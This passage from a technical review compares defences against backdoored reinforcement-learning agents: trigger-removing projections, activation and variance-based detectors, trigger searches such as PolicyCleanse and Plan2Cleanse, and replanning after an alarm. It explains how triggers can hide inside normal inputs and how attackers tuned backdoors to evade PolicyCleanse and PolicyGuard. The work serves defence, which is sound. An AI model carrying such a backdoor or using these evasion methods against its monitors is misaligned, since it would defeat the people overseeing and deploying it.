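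Projection removed the white square but not the missing tile, regardless of the number of clean samples. In tests with 32,768 samples and safe subspaces of up to 28,000 of the 28,224 dimensions, the score improved slightly when the subspace had more than 25,000 dimensions. A larger subspace can only let more of the trigger through, so the improvement probably came from the player receiving more of the image.

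Any trigger that lies entirely inside the safe subspace provably survives projection, as the thermometer trigger (8, 8) does. Normal games contain plenty of missing tiles, so the directions that represent them are likely to be in that subspace. The experiment also shows that an attacker can make such a trigger from an ordinary part of the game. Breakout has only a few discrete moves, so this problem doesn't depend on continuous actions.

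Vyas and colleagues then tried reading the policy's neurons instead of its input. They used a different game, in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding a river of lava. In the backdoored version, the agent walked into the lava when three extra lava squares lined up with the river to form a cross. Without the trigger, both this agent and one with no backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time. The detector worked as follows:

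1. Run the policy for 10,000 episodes without the trigger and record how strongly its neurons activate.
2. For each neuron, find a normal range, such as the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. During operation, count the neurons outside their normal range.
4. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

The best version of the detector caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. Vyas and colleagues give its highest AUROC as 0.96 in their introduction and 0.98 in their results. This is encouraging, because the detector learned only from clean episodes and needs very little computation. It makes sense that a trigger can blend into the picture but stand out inside the network, since the network has to respond to it differently for the backdoor to work.

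However, Vyas and colleagues never tried the detector on the missing tile, so the two experiments don't show that it succeeds where projection failed. They also picked the best result from nine sets of percentile ranges and 80 thresholds, using episodes in which they knew whether the trigger was present. A defender would have to choose a threshold without that knowledge. The method also needs access to the network's internal activations, which the mobile-network operators in *ORAN-DEFEND* don't have. Because the detector only raises an alarm, they suggest responding with an output-side fallback, such as handing a car over to a human driver.

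*ORAN-DEFEND* provides the best evidence that a filter can detect a trigger that projection leaves behind. In tests with the whole corruption instead of only the part that projection deletes, the alarm based on distance from the safe subspace had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62 for three of the four backdoors. Some corrupted inputs were closer to the safe subspace than clean ones. A small neural network given ratios between measurements, checks for physical consistency and summary statistics had an AUROC of 1.00 for all four backdoors.

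Each of those inputs contained 160 continuous numbers spread over 20 time steps, so neither continuity nor time prevented accurate screening. But the network was a classifier that learned from both clean and corrupted examples, and all four backdoors used the same basic corruption. The inputs therefore contained enough information to expose the attack, but a defender who hadn't seen the attack before might not be able to find that information.

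### What "infeasible" can fairly mean

The claim is reasonable if the emphasis is on "fine-grained". A defender who has never seen the trigger has no practical way to block every triggering sequence without also blocking some normal play. This judgement is well supported but not proven in general, because the proofs cover only filters that read one observation at a time and filters that use linear projection. When the trigger is a real movement, the observation of it is already accurate, so even a defender with a perfect detector would have no more accurate observation to replace it with.

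Coarse screening of continuous inputs is still possible, and Plan2Cleanse depends on it to detect moves near a known trigger. A simulator can supply the opponent's exact action for this check, but a robot in the real world would have to infer the action from the opponent's movement.

A false alarm from this check wastes computation and may lead to a worse action if the simulation is wrong. But the policy still receives the true observation, and its original action remains one of the candidates in the search.

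## Detecting hidden triggers and suspicious steps

A safeguard that acts only after an alarm can't correct the steps its detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 75% of triggered steps and the response finds a good action for 90% of those. The safeguard then corrects about 68% of triggered steps (0.75 × 0.9), and even a perfect response would correct only 75%.

Before deploying a policy, defenders can look for a backdoor by searching in a simulator for opponent moves that make the policy fail. During deployment, they can score each step by how unusual it is and raise an alarm when the score is high. Searching takes many simulated games but produces actual examples of triggers. Scoring can be done without such examples, provided the defender has a good record of normal behaviour.

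### Training an opponent to find triggers

To search for triggers, Guo and colleagues' PolicyCleanse trains a second policy to play against the suspect one. This probing opponent receives the negative of the suspect policy's reward, so it learns moves that hurt the suspect. Training works as follows:

1. Start a game from a fixed random seed, which determines the starting conditions.
2. Let the probing opponent move for 10 steps in a humanoid game, or 40 in the ant race.
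3. Make it stand still for 50 steps while the suspect policy keeps playing, because a backdoored policy takes time to fail.
4. Give the opponent +1,000 if the humanoid falls or the ant's reward drops far below its usual range. Otherwise, give it −1,000.
5. Update the opponent with PPO and play again.

The suspect policy doesn't change during this process, and the defender only has to play against it, not look inside it.

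Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game. They treated an agent as backdoored if the opponent found a trigger from any seed. Three seeds were enough to catch every backdoored agent, while one seed caught about 80% in three of the games. The search found no triggers in clean agents. Finding a trigger usually took fewer than 1,000 rounds of training, or about two and a half hours per agent.

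An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the policy fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues tried this with one agent in each of four games. In every game, they could adjust how badly the triggered policy played until PolicyCleanse no longer found a trigger in 5,000 rounds. But the triggered agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three of the games, the triggered agent failed only about as often as a clean one, so evading detection had removed most of the attack's effect.

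### Searching a tree of opponent moves

Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers without training an opponent. Chen and colleagues build a tree that starts from one state of the game. Each branch is a move that the opponent could make, so each path through the tree is a possible trigger. The score of a path is the policy's discounted return with the sign reversed:

Q = −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a common planning method. It adds a move to the tree and runs the simulator forward, and the score determines where it searches next. A high score means the policy did badly.

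The search can't try every combination of a humanoid opponent's 17 torques, so it needs a way to choose which ones to try. Plan2Cleanse adapts a method that Kim, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (2020).

The method divides the action space into Voronoi cells. Each move that the search has already tried has its own cell, which contains every move closer to it than to any other tried move. To choose the next move, the search does one of two things:

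- **Explore:** with probability ω, it picks a random move from the whole action space.
- **Refine:** otherwise, it picks a random move from the cell around the best move so far.

Suppose the opponent controls one torque between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with scores of 1, 6 and 2. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring moves, at 0.35 and 0.7, so the best cell, the one around 0.5, runs from 0.35 to 0.7. If ω is 0.3, the search has a 70% chance of refining inside that cell and a 30% chance of picking from the full range. Suppose it picks 0.6, which scores 8. The best cell now runs from 0.55 to 0.75. Its width has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.2, so later refinements will be more precise.

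Exploration tends to land in the largest cells, where the search has tried the fewest moves. Kim and colleagues explain that the search can refine around a tried move by drawing random moves and discarding any that are closer to a different one. It therefore never has to calculate the cell boundaries, which would be difficult in 17 dimensions.

After each simulation, the search updates the scores of the earlier moves on the path. The backup rule for a move *a* in state *s* is

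Q(*s*, *a*) ← −*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the policy's immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all the follow-up moves tried so far. Suppose a move costs the policy 1 point immediately, and the search has tried two follow-ups with scores of 2 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the move's score is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Averaging the follow-ups would give only 6.4. Taking the maximum keeps the search interested in a move that is dangerous only when a particular move follows it.

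Using the maximum makes sense for Kim and colleagues because their simulator is deterministic, so a sequence that works once will work again. In a noisy simulator, a lucky result could give a harmless move a high score. Chen and colleagues replay each candidate trigger to check that it works reliably. They also added random noise to the rewards, though not to the robots' movements. This barely changed the detection rate and produced no false alarms in 100,000 episodes.

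### From triggers to a map of dangerous regions

Once the search confirms a trigger, Plan2Cleanse stores the states and moves that led to the failure. It also marks a set number of earlier states as dangerous so it can raise an alarm before the opponent finishes the trigger. During deployment, an opponent's move inside a dangerous Voronoi cell raises the alarm and starts replanning.

The map can't be more precise than its cells. In the one-torque example, suppose the policy fails only when the torque is between 0.58 and 0.62. The dangerous cell around 0.6 covers 0.55 to 0.75, so a harmless torque of 0.7 would raise an alarm. Trying more moves would make the cell smaller. The published algorithm also doesn't specify how to match the current state to a stored one, and in a continuous state space the two will almost never be identical.

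Chen and colleagues compared their search with PolicyCleanse and with random moves. They trained ten backdoored policies for each environment and ran each method from 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds from which each method found at least one trigger. In the mobile-network simulator, one phone sends signal measurements designed to activate a backdoor in the network controller, and a trigger counts if another phone loses its connection. "Responsiveness" is how readily the backdoor activates.

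| Environment | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Ant race | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Network, high responsiveness | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Network, moderate responsiveness | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Network, minimal responsiveness | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

Plan2Cleanse did much better than PolicyCleanse except on the most responsive network backdoors, where the two were about equal. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse barely beat random moves. Plan2Cleanse was also faster, averaging 46 simulated steps per trigger for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. The limit of 1,000 episodes may have hurt PolicyCleanse, which Guo and colleagues had originally run for longer. Chen and colleagues note that it had reached about 80% in the humanoid race with 3,000 episodes.

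These are rates per seed, not the share of backdoored policies that each method would catch. A defender deciding whether to reject a policy can try several seeds and needs to find only one trigger. If seeds were independent, Plan2Cleanse would need 4 for a 99% chance of exposing one of the least responsive network backdoors, and PolicyCleanse would need 36. For humanoids, PolicyCleanse would need only 5, so its lower rate there mostly means that detection takes more computation.

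The rates are less reassuring for a defender who wants to use the map during deployment, because a seed counts as a success once the search finds one trigger, even if it missed many others. If the attacker uses a missed trigger, the map helps only if that trigger falls inside a region the search found.

### Triggers that a search can miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a search with a limited budget may miss rare triggers. How likely this is depends on whether the policy gets gradually worse as the search gets closer to a trigger.

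Suppose a trigger consists of ten moves, each of which must fall in a particular tenth of the action space. If every correct move makes the policy do slightly worse, the search can find the moves one at a time, with about 10 tries for each and 100 in total. If performance drops only when all ten are correct, the search has to guess the whole sequence at once, which takes about 10 billion random tries on average.

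A single-step trigger can cause the same problem if it works only in a tiny region. Kim and colleagues prove that their search approaches the best possible score, but they assume that scores fall off gradually around at least one best point *x*\*:

f(*x*\*) − f(*x*) ≤ L × d(*x*, *x*\*)

Here f is the score, d is the distance between two points, and L limits how steeply the score can fall. If a trigger lowers the policy's score by 1,000 points but works only within 0.001 of one exact move, L has to be at least 1,000/0.001, or a million. The search then has almost no slope to follow and has to find the region by chance.

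An unresponsive backdoor is also hard to find because the policy may behave normally when the search tries a correct trigger, so the search moves on. This is probably why both methods did worst on the least responsive network backdoors, although Plan2Cleanse's performance fell much less.

Both searches also depend on the backdoor reducing the reward. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, object that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. For example, a robot could reach its goal on time while passing dangerously close to a person. Chen and colleagues answer that a defender can replace the reward with another measure of harm, such as instability or a safety violation. That would work for the robot if the defender measured its distance from people.

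### Scoring each step against normal behaviour

PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang, June 2026) scores the current state together with the policy's action, so a defender could block a suspicious action before the robot executes it.

The score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The variance is low near examples in the training data and high far from them. In the simplest case, with a single training example and no noise, the variance at distance *d* is

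variance = 1 − k², where k = exp(−*d*²/2)

The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3. PolicyGuard fits its full model to 20,000 recorded episodes. A recurrent neural network summarizes each step and its history, and the model measures the distance between these summaries. The model learns to predict the final reward, but the detector uses only the variance.

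This model was built to read complete games, whereas a detector has to judge the current step before the rest of the game has happened. Guo and Huang fill in the missing part with pseudo trajectories:

1. Take the real states and actions from the start of the game up to the current step, *t*.
2. Take a recorded game from the clean environment and remove its first *t* steps.
3. Join the remaining steps to the real ones.
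4. Run the combined sequence through the model and record the variance at step *t*.
5. Repeat this with other recorded games, discard the lowest and highest quarters of the variances, and average the rest.

At step 50 of a 200-step game, each pseudo trajectory has 50 real steps and 150 borrowed ones. The transition between them may be physically impossible. For example, a robot may be lying on its back at step 50 and running at step 51. But the network processes the steps in order, so the borrowed steps can't affect its summary of step 50. They affect only the part of the model that compares whole games. Detection worked best with more than 64 pseudo trajectories.

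### How well the scores work

PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers placed in Atari images and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves. Its weakest result was 0.766, in the ant race. The STRIP detector did better on the image triggers, at 0.900, but it needs the probability that the policy assigned to each action, while PolicyGuard needs only the states and the chosen actions.

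PolicyGuard's advantage was clearest on backdoors hard-coded as if-statements, where it averaged 0.868 for image triggers and 0.878 for opponent moves. PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing, and neither did a method for reconstructing image triggers, which scored 0.500.

Guo and Huang argue that an if-statement defeats methods based on gradients or optimisation because it bypasses the policy's learned parameters. This can't fully explain the result for PolicyCleanse, which never uses the suspect policy's parameters. A more likely reason is that an if-statement doesn't respond to inputs that almost match the trigger, so the probing opponent gets no signal that it is getting closer. Plan2Cleanse might have the same difficulty, but Guo and Huang left it out of the comparison because they considered it inapplicable to their setting. Another method, SHINE, still averaged 0.826 and 0.810 on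 hard-coded backdoors, though it has to wait until an episode ends.

A defender can't work out from an AUROC how many alarms to expect. Guo and Huang report PolicyGuard's error rates on two Atari games against Q-Incept, an attack that places its trigger in the image. PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps in both.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a normal 200-step game would produce about 20 false alarms. The problem is worse when triggers are rare. If one step in 1,000 is triggered, then 100,000 steps contain 100 triggered ones. The detector would catch about 75 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A defender could raise the threshold, but would then miss more attacks.

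Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious steps in a row. BehaviorGuard does this with a simpler score. It compares the probability of each action with its average in clean runs:

drift = ½ × the sum of ((*p* − μ)/σ)² over all actions

Here *p* is the current probability of an action, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If an action normally has a probability of 0.30 ± 0.05 and it rises to 0.90, that action alone adds 72 to the score. Yu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean steps exceed it, and the system intervenes only after five such steps in a row. If false positives were independent, about one in 3 million five-step stretches of a clean run would trigger an intervention. Real false positives tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more common.

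The wait lets at least four bad actions through. Guo and Huang found that backdoored agents usually failed only after at least 7 consecutive bad actions in Atari games and 10 in the robot games, so there may still be time to respond, but four bad actions may be too many for a car that is about to hit something.

BehaviorGuard's AUROC was above 0.90 in every Atari game tested. Both studies used the same basic attack, TrojDRL, on Atari games, but Yu and colleagues tested more variants of it and one more game than Guo and Huang, so the figures don't show which detector is better. The score as written requires a probability for each action in a list, which a policy that outputs joint torques doesn't provide. Yu and colleagues report good results in three robot games that they describe as continuous, but leave extending their drift constraint to continuous-action policies for future work.

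### Attackers who know about the score

An attacker could try to train a backdoor whose bad actions have normal scores. Guo and Huang tested this in the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass. They added noise to the policy's normal actions until the variance matched that of ordinary steps, about 0.035. They then trained a policy to take these altered actions when it encountered the trigger.

The policy didn't learn the backdoor when 40% or less of the training data was poisoned. With more poisoned data, the attack began to work, but the policy played much worse without the trigger, and the triggered steps had high scores again. In a separate test on Breakout, the attacker designed an image trigger to keep the variance low. PolicyGuard still had an AUROC of 0.837 after Guo and Huang refitted its model to the new policy.

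These results are encouraging, but they cover only three games and two ways of evading the detector. Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher expected scores than normal ones, assuming that triggered steps lie farther from the normal data. The proof would not apply to an attacker who could break that assumption, so the case for PolicyGuard depends on the experiments.

PolicyGuard's accuracy also fell sharply when random noise in the observations exceeded a magnitude of 0.2. Guo and Huang tested it only in simulation, and a real robot with worn sensors could look suspicious even with no attacker present.

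### What each detector needs

| Method | Simulator | Clean data | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Yes, for many full games | No | Can play against it |
| Plan2Cleanse | Yes, for a tree search | No | Can play against it |
| PolicyGuard | Not during deployment | Yes, 20,000 episodes | States and chosen actions |
| BehaviorGuard | Not during deployment | Yes, 1,000 episodes in a timing test | Action probabilities |

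PolicyCleanse's search doesn't need the policy's parameters. Chen and colleagues list the method as needing them, but that applies to its repair stage, which retrains the policy.

The two searches need no recorded clean data, but the defender still has to be able to recognize failure. This is easy when a humanoid falls over. For ants, both searches need reference games to establish the usual range of rewards. Plan2Cleanse also has to return to earlier states to try different moves from them. If the policy has a memory that the defender can't read or reset, it has to replay the game from the start.

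PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard do not need a simulator during deployment, but like projection, they depend on a clean, representative sample of normal operation. Yu and colleagues expect BehaviorGuard to need recalibration for new opponents or an updated policy.

PolicyGuard's alarm also doesn't provide a better action. Guo and Huang leave the response to other methods and suggest a safe default action as one option. The alarm could instead start Plan2Cleanse's replanning, which might protect against triggers the search had missed, but neither study tested the two together.

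## Replanning the action when a threat is detected

After an alarm, replanning searches for a better action to execute without changing the observation or the policy. Chen and colleagues argue for it mostly on practical grounds. A defender who can't inspect or retrain a policy can still ask it for actions and try them in a simulator. The original policy runs unchanged unless a known danger appears and takes over again once the danger has passed, so it keeps its ordinary skill.

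They also expect small corrections to be enough. A backdoor switches on as soon as the trigger appears, but the harm usually builds over several steps as the robot drifts from its normal movement. If the defender corrects the first few steps, the robot may never drift far enough to fall.

### How Plan2Cleanse picks a new action

Once the defender has a map of dangerous opponent moves, Plan2Cleanse does the following at every step of a real game:

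1. Check whether the opponent's move lies in a dangerous cell of the map. If it doesn't, execute the policy's action as usual.
2. If it does, copy the current state into a simulator and let the policy play on for *H* steps. This shows what would happen without an intervention.
3. Go back to the same state and play on again, but add random noise to the policy's actions for the first few steps.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are *N* rollouts in total.
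5. Execute the first action of the rollout with the highest return.

The return of a rollout is the discounted sum of the policy's own rewards:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each number in the action, so all 17 of a humanoid's torques change a little.

Suppose the policy controls one torque and proposes 0.60, with γ = 0.9 and H = 4. The simulator gives these results:

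| First action | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the policy's own) | 1, 0, −2, −5 | −4.27 |
| 0.71 | 1, 1, −1, −3 | −1.10 |
| 0.48 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.44 |

The system executes 0.48, even though it has the lowest immediate reward.

In Chen and colleagues' published procedure, the planner in effect tries *N* random variations on the policy's behaviour and keeps the best one. They call this a tree search, but it is simpler than one. Every rollout starts from the current state with fresh noise, so two rollouts almost never share an action.

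### Why the original action stays in the running

During a false alarm, the policy's own action is probably good, and the planner replaces it only if another candidate scores higher in simulation. A false alarm should therefore rarely lead to a much worse action.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a heuristic, and it isn't a guarantee. The score covers only *H* steps, so the action with the best score can still cause a fall later. The simulation also depends on a guess about the opponent's next moves, which comes from a stand-in opponent.

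Even with a perfect simulator, a rollout's score could be misleading, because it depends on a whole sequence of noisy actions and the system executes only the first. If the alarm then clears, the policy's ordinary action comes next instead of the follow-up that made the first action look good.

Errors in the simulator weaken the protection further, because the planner picks the action with the highest estimate out of hundreds. Suppose a false alarm triggers replanning when the policy's own action is the best available, and 499 alternatives are each 1 point worse. If the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the original action would get the top score only about 3% of the time, and the robot would otherwise do something worse. The real effect would be smaller because similar actions tend to have similar errors, but it would grow with the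 number of candidates.

### Results under attack

In the humanoid race, a benign policy won 47.0% of its games against an opponent performing the triggers, while the backdoored policy won 34.7%. Retraining the backdoored policy with PolicyCleanse raised its win rate to 39.7%, and replanning raised it to 53.3%.

These backdoors were fairly mild. The trigger lowered the policy's performance by about 12 points, compared with about 37 for the humanoid in the original BACKDOORL experiments. We can't tell from this result whether replanning could rescue a policy that fails almost every time.

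It is also odd that the defended policy beat the benign one. Chen and colleagues say that replanning stabilises the robot as well as removing the backdoor's effect. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may then have nothing to do with backdoors, since only the defended robot could test 500 futures before acting. Without a comparison to a benign policy with the same planner, we can't tell how much of the backdoor's damage replanning undid.

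In the ant race, replanning won 31.3% of games, while retraining with PolicyCleanse won 40.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to triggers whose effects are subtler and more spread out over time.

The mobile-network results were better. With a benign controller, the average data rate was 12.1 GB/s. Under attack, replanning kept it above 11.5 GB/s, about 95% of the benign rate, even for the moderately and minimally responsive backdoors. PolicyCleanse recovered less and fell further behind as the backdoors became less responsive.

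The Atari games allow a direct comparison with input cleaning, using the subspace projection from Bharti and colleagues. The attacker placed a small patch in the image on about a quarter of steps in Pong and a fifth in Breakout. To find the patch, Plan2Cleanse divides the image into 49 squares and covers them one at a time. If covering a square repeatedly changes the policy's choice, that square probably contains the trigger. Plan2Cleanse uses these altered images only to locate the trigger, and it still responds by changing the action.

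| Defence | Pong, attacked | Pong, clean | Breakout, attacked | Breakout, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Projection | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Replanning | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

Projection scored slightly higher during attacks, and its score was the same with or without the trigger, as the theory predicts when projection removes the trigger completely. But it lowered the score slightly when there was no attack. Replanning did not lower the score in clean games because no alarm went off. On these figures, replanning has the higher average score unless more than about 54% of Pong games, or 60% of Breakout games, are under attack.

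Replanning was more sensitive to the size of the patch. In Pong, it scored 0.993 against a patch 3 pixels wide, 0.950 against 4 pixels and 0.753 against 5.

### What each intervention costs

Chen and colleagues give two sets of figures for the computation required, one in the text and one in a table of settings. Each entry below is the number of rollouts times the number of steps per rollout.

| Task | Text | Table of settings |
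|---|---|---|
| Humanoid and ant races | 500 × 4 = 2,000 | 500 × 5 = 2,500 |
| Mobile network | 50 × 1 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Pong | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 30 × 20 = 600 |
| Breakout | 30 × 20 = 600 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |

The Pong and Breakout budgets appear to have been accidentally swapped. The step counts here follow the text, so one intervention in a robot race takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

In the network task, an intervention took 26.1 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer. Controllers of this kind have between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to respond, so replanning is fast enough for most of that range but too slow for those with the shortest deadlines.

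The robot races have no equivalent timing. At the network simulator's pace of about half a millisecond per step, 2,000 steps would take about a second. A physics simulator could be faster or slower, and the rollouts could run in parallel. A real humanoid that is losing its balance would keep falling while the planner works, because it can't be paused like a simulated race.

Large policies make the problem worse because every simulated step requires another policy query. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that one query to their robot's policy takes 180 milliseconds. At that speed, 2,000 queries in a row would take six minutes. Even if all 500 rollouts ran in parallel with no loss of speed, they would take 0.7 seconds.

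### Replanning for robot arms

Similar methods exist for robot arms, many of which now run on vision-language-action models. These are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output a short sequence of movements. The studies below test whether replanning helps a policy recover from ordinary failures, such as a dropped object or a blocked view, but not whether it can defeat an attacker.

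Crosby and colleagues' method is the closest to Plan2Cleanse. It detects threats without a map of known triggers. A neural network learns from recorded successes and failures to estimate how close the policy is to finishing its task, and the method raises an alarm when progress stalls. The planner then queries the policy once for its action, tries variations in a learned simulator, executes a short correction and returns control to the policy.

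Crosby and colleagues calculate the covariance matrix of the policy's past action sequences and vary the action only along the main directions, rather than adding plain random noise. This keeps the candidates close to movements that a robot might sensibly make. In one case, 13 of the 60 directions covered 98% of the variation. Bharti and colleagues use the same mathematics to clean observations.

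Success rose from 72.6% to 81.5% on ten simulated tabletop tasks with shifted starting positions for the robot and objects, and from 40% to 60% on a real arm with a different policy. Each round of planning took 108 milliseconds, partly because the planner doesn't query the policy inside its rollouts.

#### ForkCast

Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, do without an alarm. At regular intervals, their system compares three options:

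- **Continue** with the policy's own actions.
- **Look again** by moving the camera to a better view of the object and asking the policy for new actions.
- **Replan** the arm's path to the object with a separate motion planner.

A learned world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, forecasts how the scene would look 64 steps later under each option. A second network scores each forecast for progress on the task. The system executes the highest-scoring option, or continues with the policy's actions if there is a tie.

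Looking again falls between changing the input and changing the output. The system changes what the policy observes by moving a real camera, so the new observation is as accurate as the old one.

Wen and colleagues tested ForkCast on five simulated tasks. In some trials the target object slipped 4 centimetres, and in others a thin pillar hid it from the camera. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

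| Strategy | No disturbance | Slip | Hidden object | Both disturbances pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 53.3 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Look again on a fixed schedule | 36.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| Replan on a fixed schedule | 70.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| ForkCast | 76.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Perfect knowledge of each option's progress | 83.3 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The wrong intervention can do harm. Looking again on a schedule reduced success from 53.3% to 36.7% when nothing was wrong, and replanning the arm's path made things worse when the object was hidden. These results support keeping the policy's own action in the comparison.

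The pooled figures come from only 60 trials per method. ForkCast succeeded in 18 (95% confidence interval 20% to 43%) and the best fixed schedule in 13 (13% to 34%). ForkCast is probably better, but the intervals overlap heavily and the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

Even with perfect knowledge of which option would make the most progress, the robot succeeded in only 19 of the 60 trials. ForkCast was already close to that, so better forecasts would add little, and the robot needed better options to choose from.

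ForkCast also improved success in four real-robot settings, with 30 trials per method in each. Wen and colleagues first had to adapt it using 360 recorded real-robot runs. Each decision takes 1.44 seconds of computation, not counting the time to generate the options or move the camera. That delay may be fine for putting a cup on a mat, but it is far too slow for a humanoid that is about to fall.

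#### Backtrack

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes a much simpler response. A small network uses the policy's internal activations to predict the chance that the attempt will fail. If that chance is high enough, the arm backs up along its recent path, and the same policy tries again. The system doesn't need a simulator or a list of candidate actions.

It reverses the movements the arm actually made, not the ones the policy commanded. If a table had blocked the arm, reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened.

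Landeg and Tambe tested three policies on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several stages each.

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Both versions had the same time limit, and retreating counted towards it, so the gains don't come from extra time. On three easier sets of tasks, the effect was smaller and sometimes slightly negative.

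The results depend on the settings. For π0.5, one version with a lower alarm threshold and longer retreats reduced success by 1.9 points. When the threshold is lowered from 0.99 to 0.90, the detector catches 96% of failing attempts instead of 80%, but its false-alarm rate triples from 2.0% to 6.1%. If 5 of 100 attempts would fail, the lower threshold catches about one more failure and causes about four more false alarms. Whether it helps overall depends on how often a needless retreat makes a good attempt fail.

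Retreating returns the arm to roughly where it was, but it doesn't move the objects back. In a separate set of simulated tasks, physical retreats raised success from 70.6% to 73.4%, while instantly resetting the arm in the simulator raised it to 76.3%. Landeg and Tambe haven't tried the method on a real robot, where a retreating arm could also knock things over.

Retreating would help a backdoored policy only if the trigger were gone by the next attempt. If the opponent is still in the triggering pose, or the policy's memory still holds that pose, the second attempt will probably activate the backdoor again.

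Policy memory is also a problem for Plan2Cleanse. Once the opponent leaves the dangerous region, the alarm stops and Plan2Cleanse returns control to a policy that may still be in its failing mode. Chen and colleagues say that replanning prevents the backdoor from activating, but changing the runner's action doesn't erase the opponent's moves from the policy's memory.

### When the simulator is wrong

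Dam, Panaganti and colleagues point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* that tree search often assumes the simulator and the real world behave identically. This works in chess, where the program knows all the rules, but a robot's simulator can have the wrong friction, motor delay or opponent.

Chen and colleagues argue that Plan2Cleanse can tolerate moderate errors because it uses short rollouts and only has to rank the candidates. This is reasonable, since an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change the ranking. But they didn't test replanning with a simulator that predicted movements incorrectly.

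Searching also tends to find actions that the simulator overrates, because an action that looks much better than it is will win the comparison. Partly for this reason, Crosby and colleagues limit their candidates to familiar movements, which they say reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) reports a related pattern in robots that choose among imagined futures, where trying more candidates improved success only when the method for choosing between them was reliable.

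A system can at least detect when its predictions are wrong. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the images a robot's model predicted with the images the robot then observes. The robot continues with its plan until the two diverge, then replans. Across six real-world tasks, this raised the success rate by 9 percentage points over a version that replanned on a fixed schedule, with 74% fewer calls to the planner. Plan2Cleanse could use a similar check to stop relying on its simulator when the predictions are wrong, but it would then need another way to choose an action.

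### Looking only a few steps ahead

A four-step rollout covers only a small part of most failures, which take dozens of steps in humanoids and over 200 in ants. If the candidates differ only in what happens 50 steps later, the planner can't tell them apart. This may be why replanning did worse for ants, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

In the earlier example of an agent at a fork, suppose the lasting rewards on the left start only at the fifth step. A four-step rollout scores left as 0 and right as 1, so the planner goes right and gives up a return of about 16.

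Short rollouts therefore work only if the early rewards help predict the eventual result. If the humanoid race gave points only for winning or losing, almost every four-step rollout would score zero. Chen and colleagues tested rewards like these, but only for finding triggers.

In the humanoid tests, the benefit of replanning stopped growing once the horizon reached four steps. That is encouraging, but the number of rollouts stayed fixed, and random noise can affect the score more in longer rollouts.

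In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) separated the effect of a short horizon from that of a bad simulator. They gave a robot-arm planner a perfect simulator and five-step rollouts, and scored each rollout by how close it came to a target. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model in place of the perfect simulator, it succeeded on 40% of the distant targets.

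The score was part of the problem, because a robot may have to move its hand away from an object to get into position to grasp it, and in a short rollout that looks like lost progress. Longer rollouts and nearer targets helped. Another solution is to score the end of each rollout by the chance of finishing the task from there, which is roughly what Crosby and colleagues' progress estimate does. But their estimate assumes that the policy will behave normally after the correction, which a policy with an active backdoor won't do.

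### Candidates from a compromised policy

Plan2Cleanse generates candidate actions by adding noise to the policy's action. When the backdoor is active, that action comes from π_fail, so the planner searches around a bad action.

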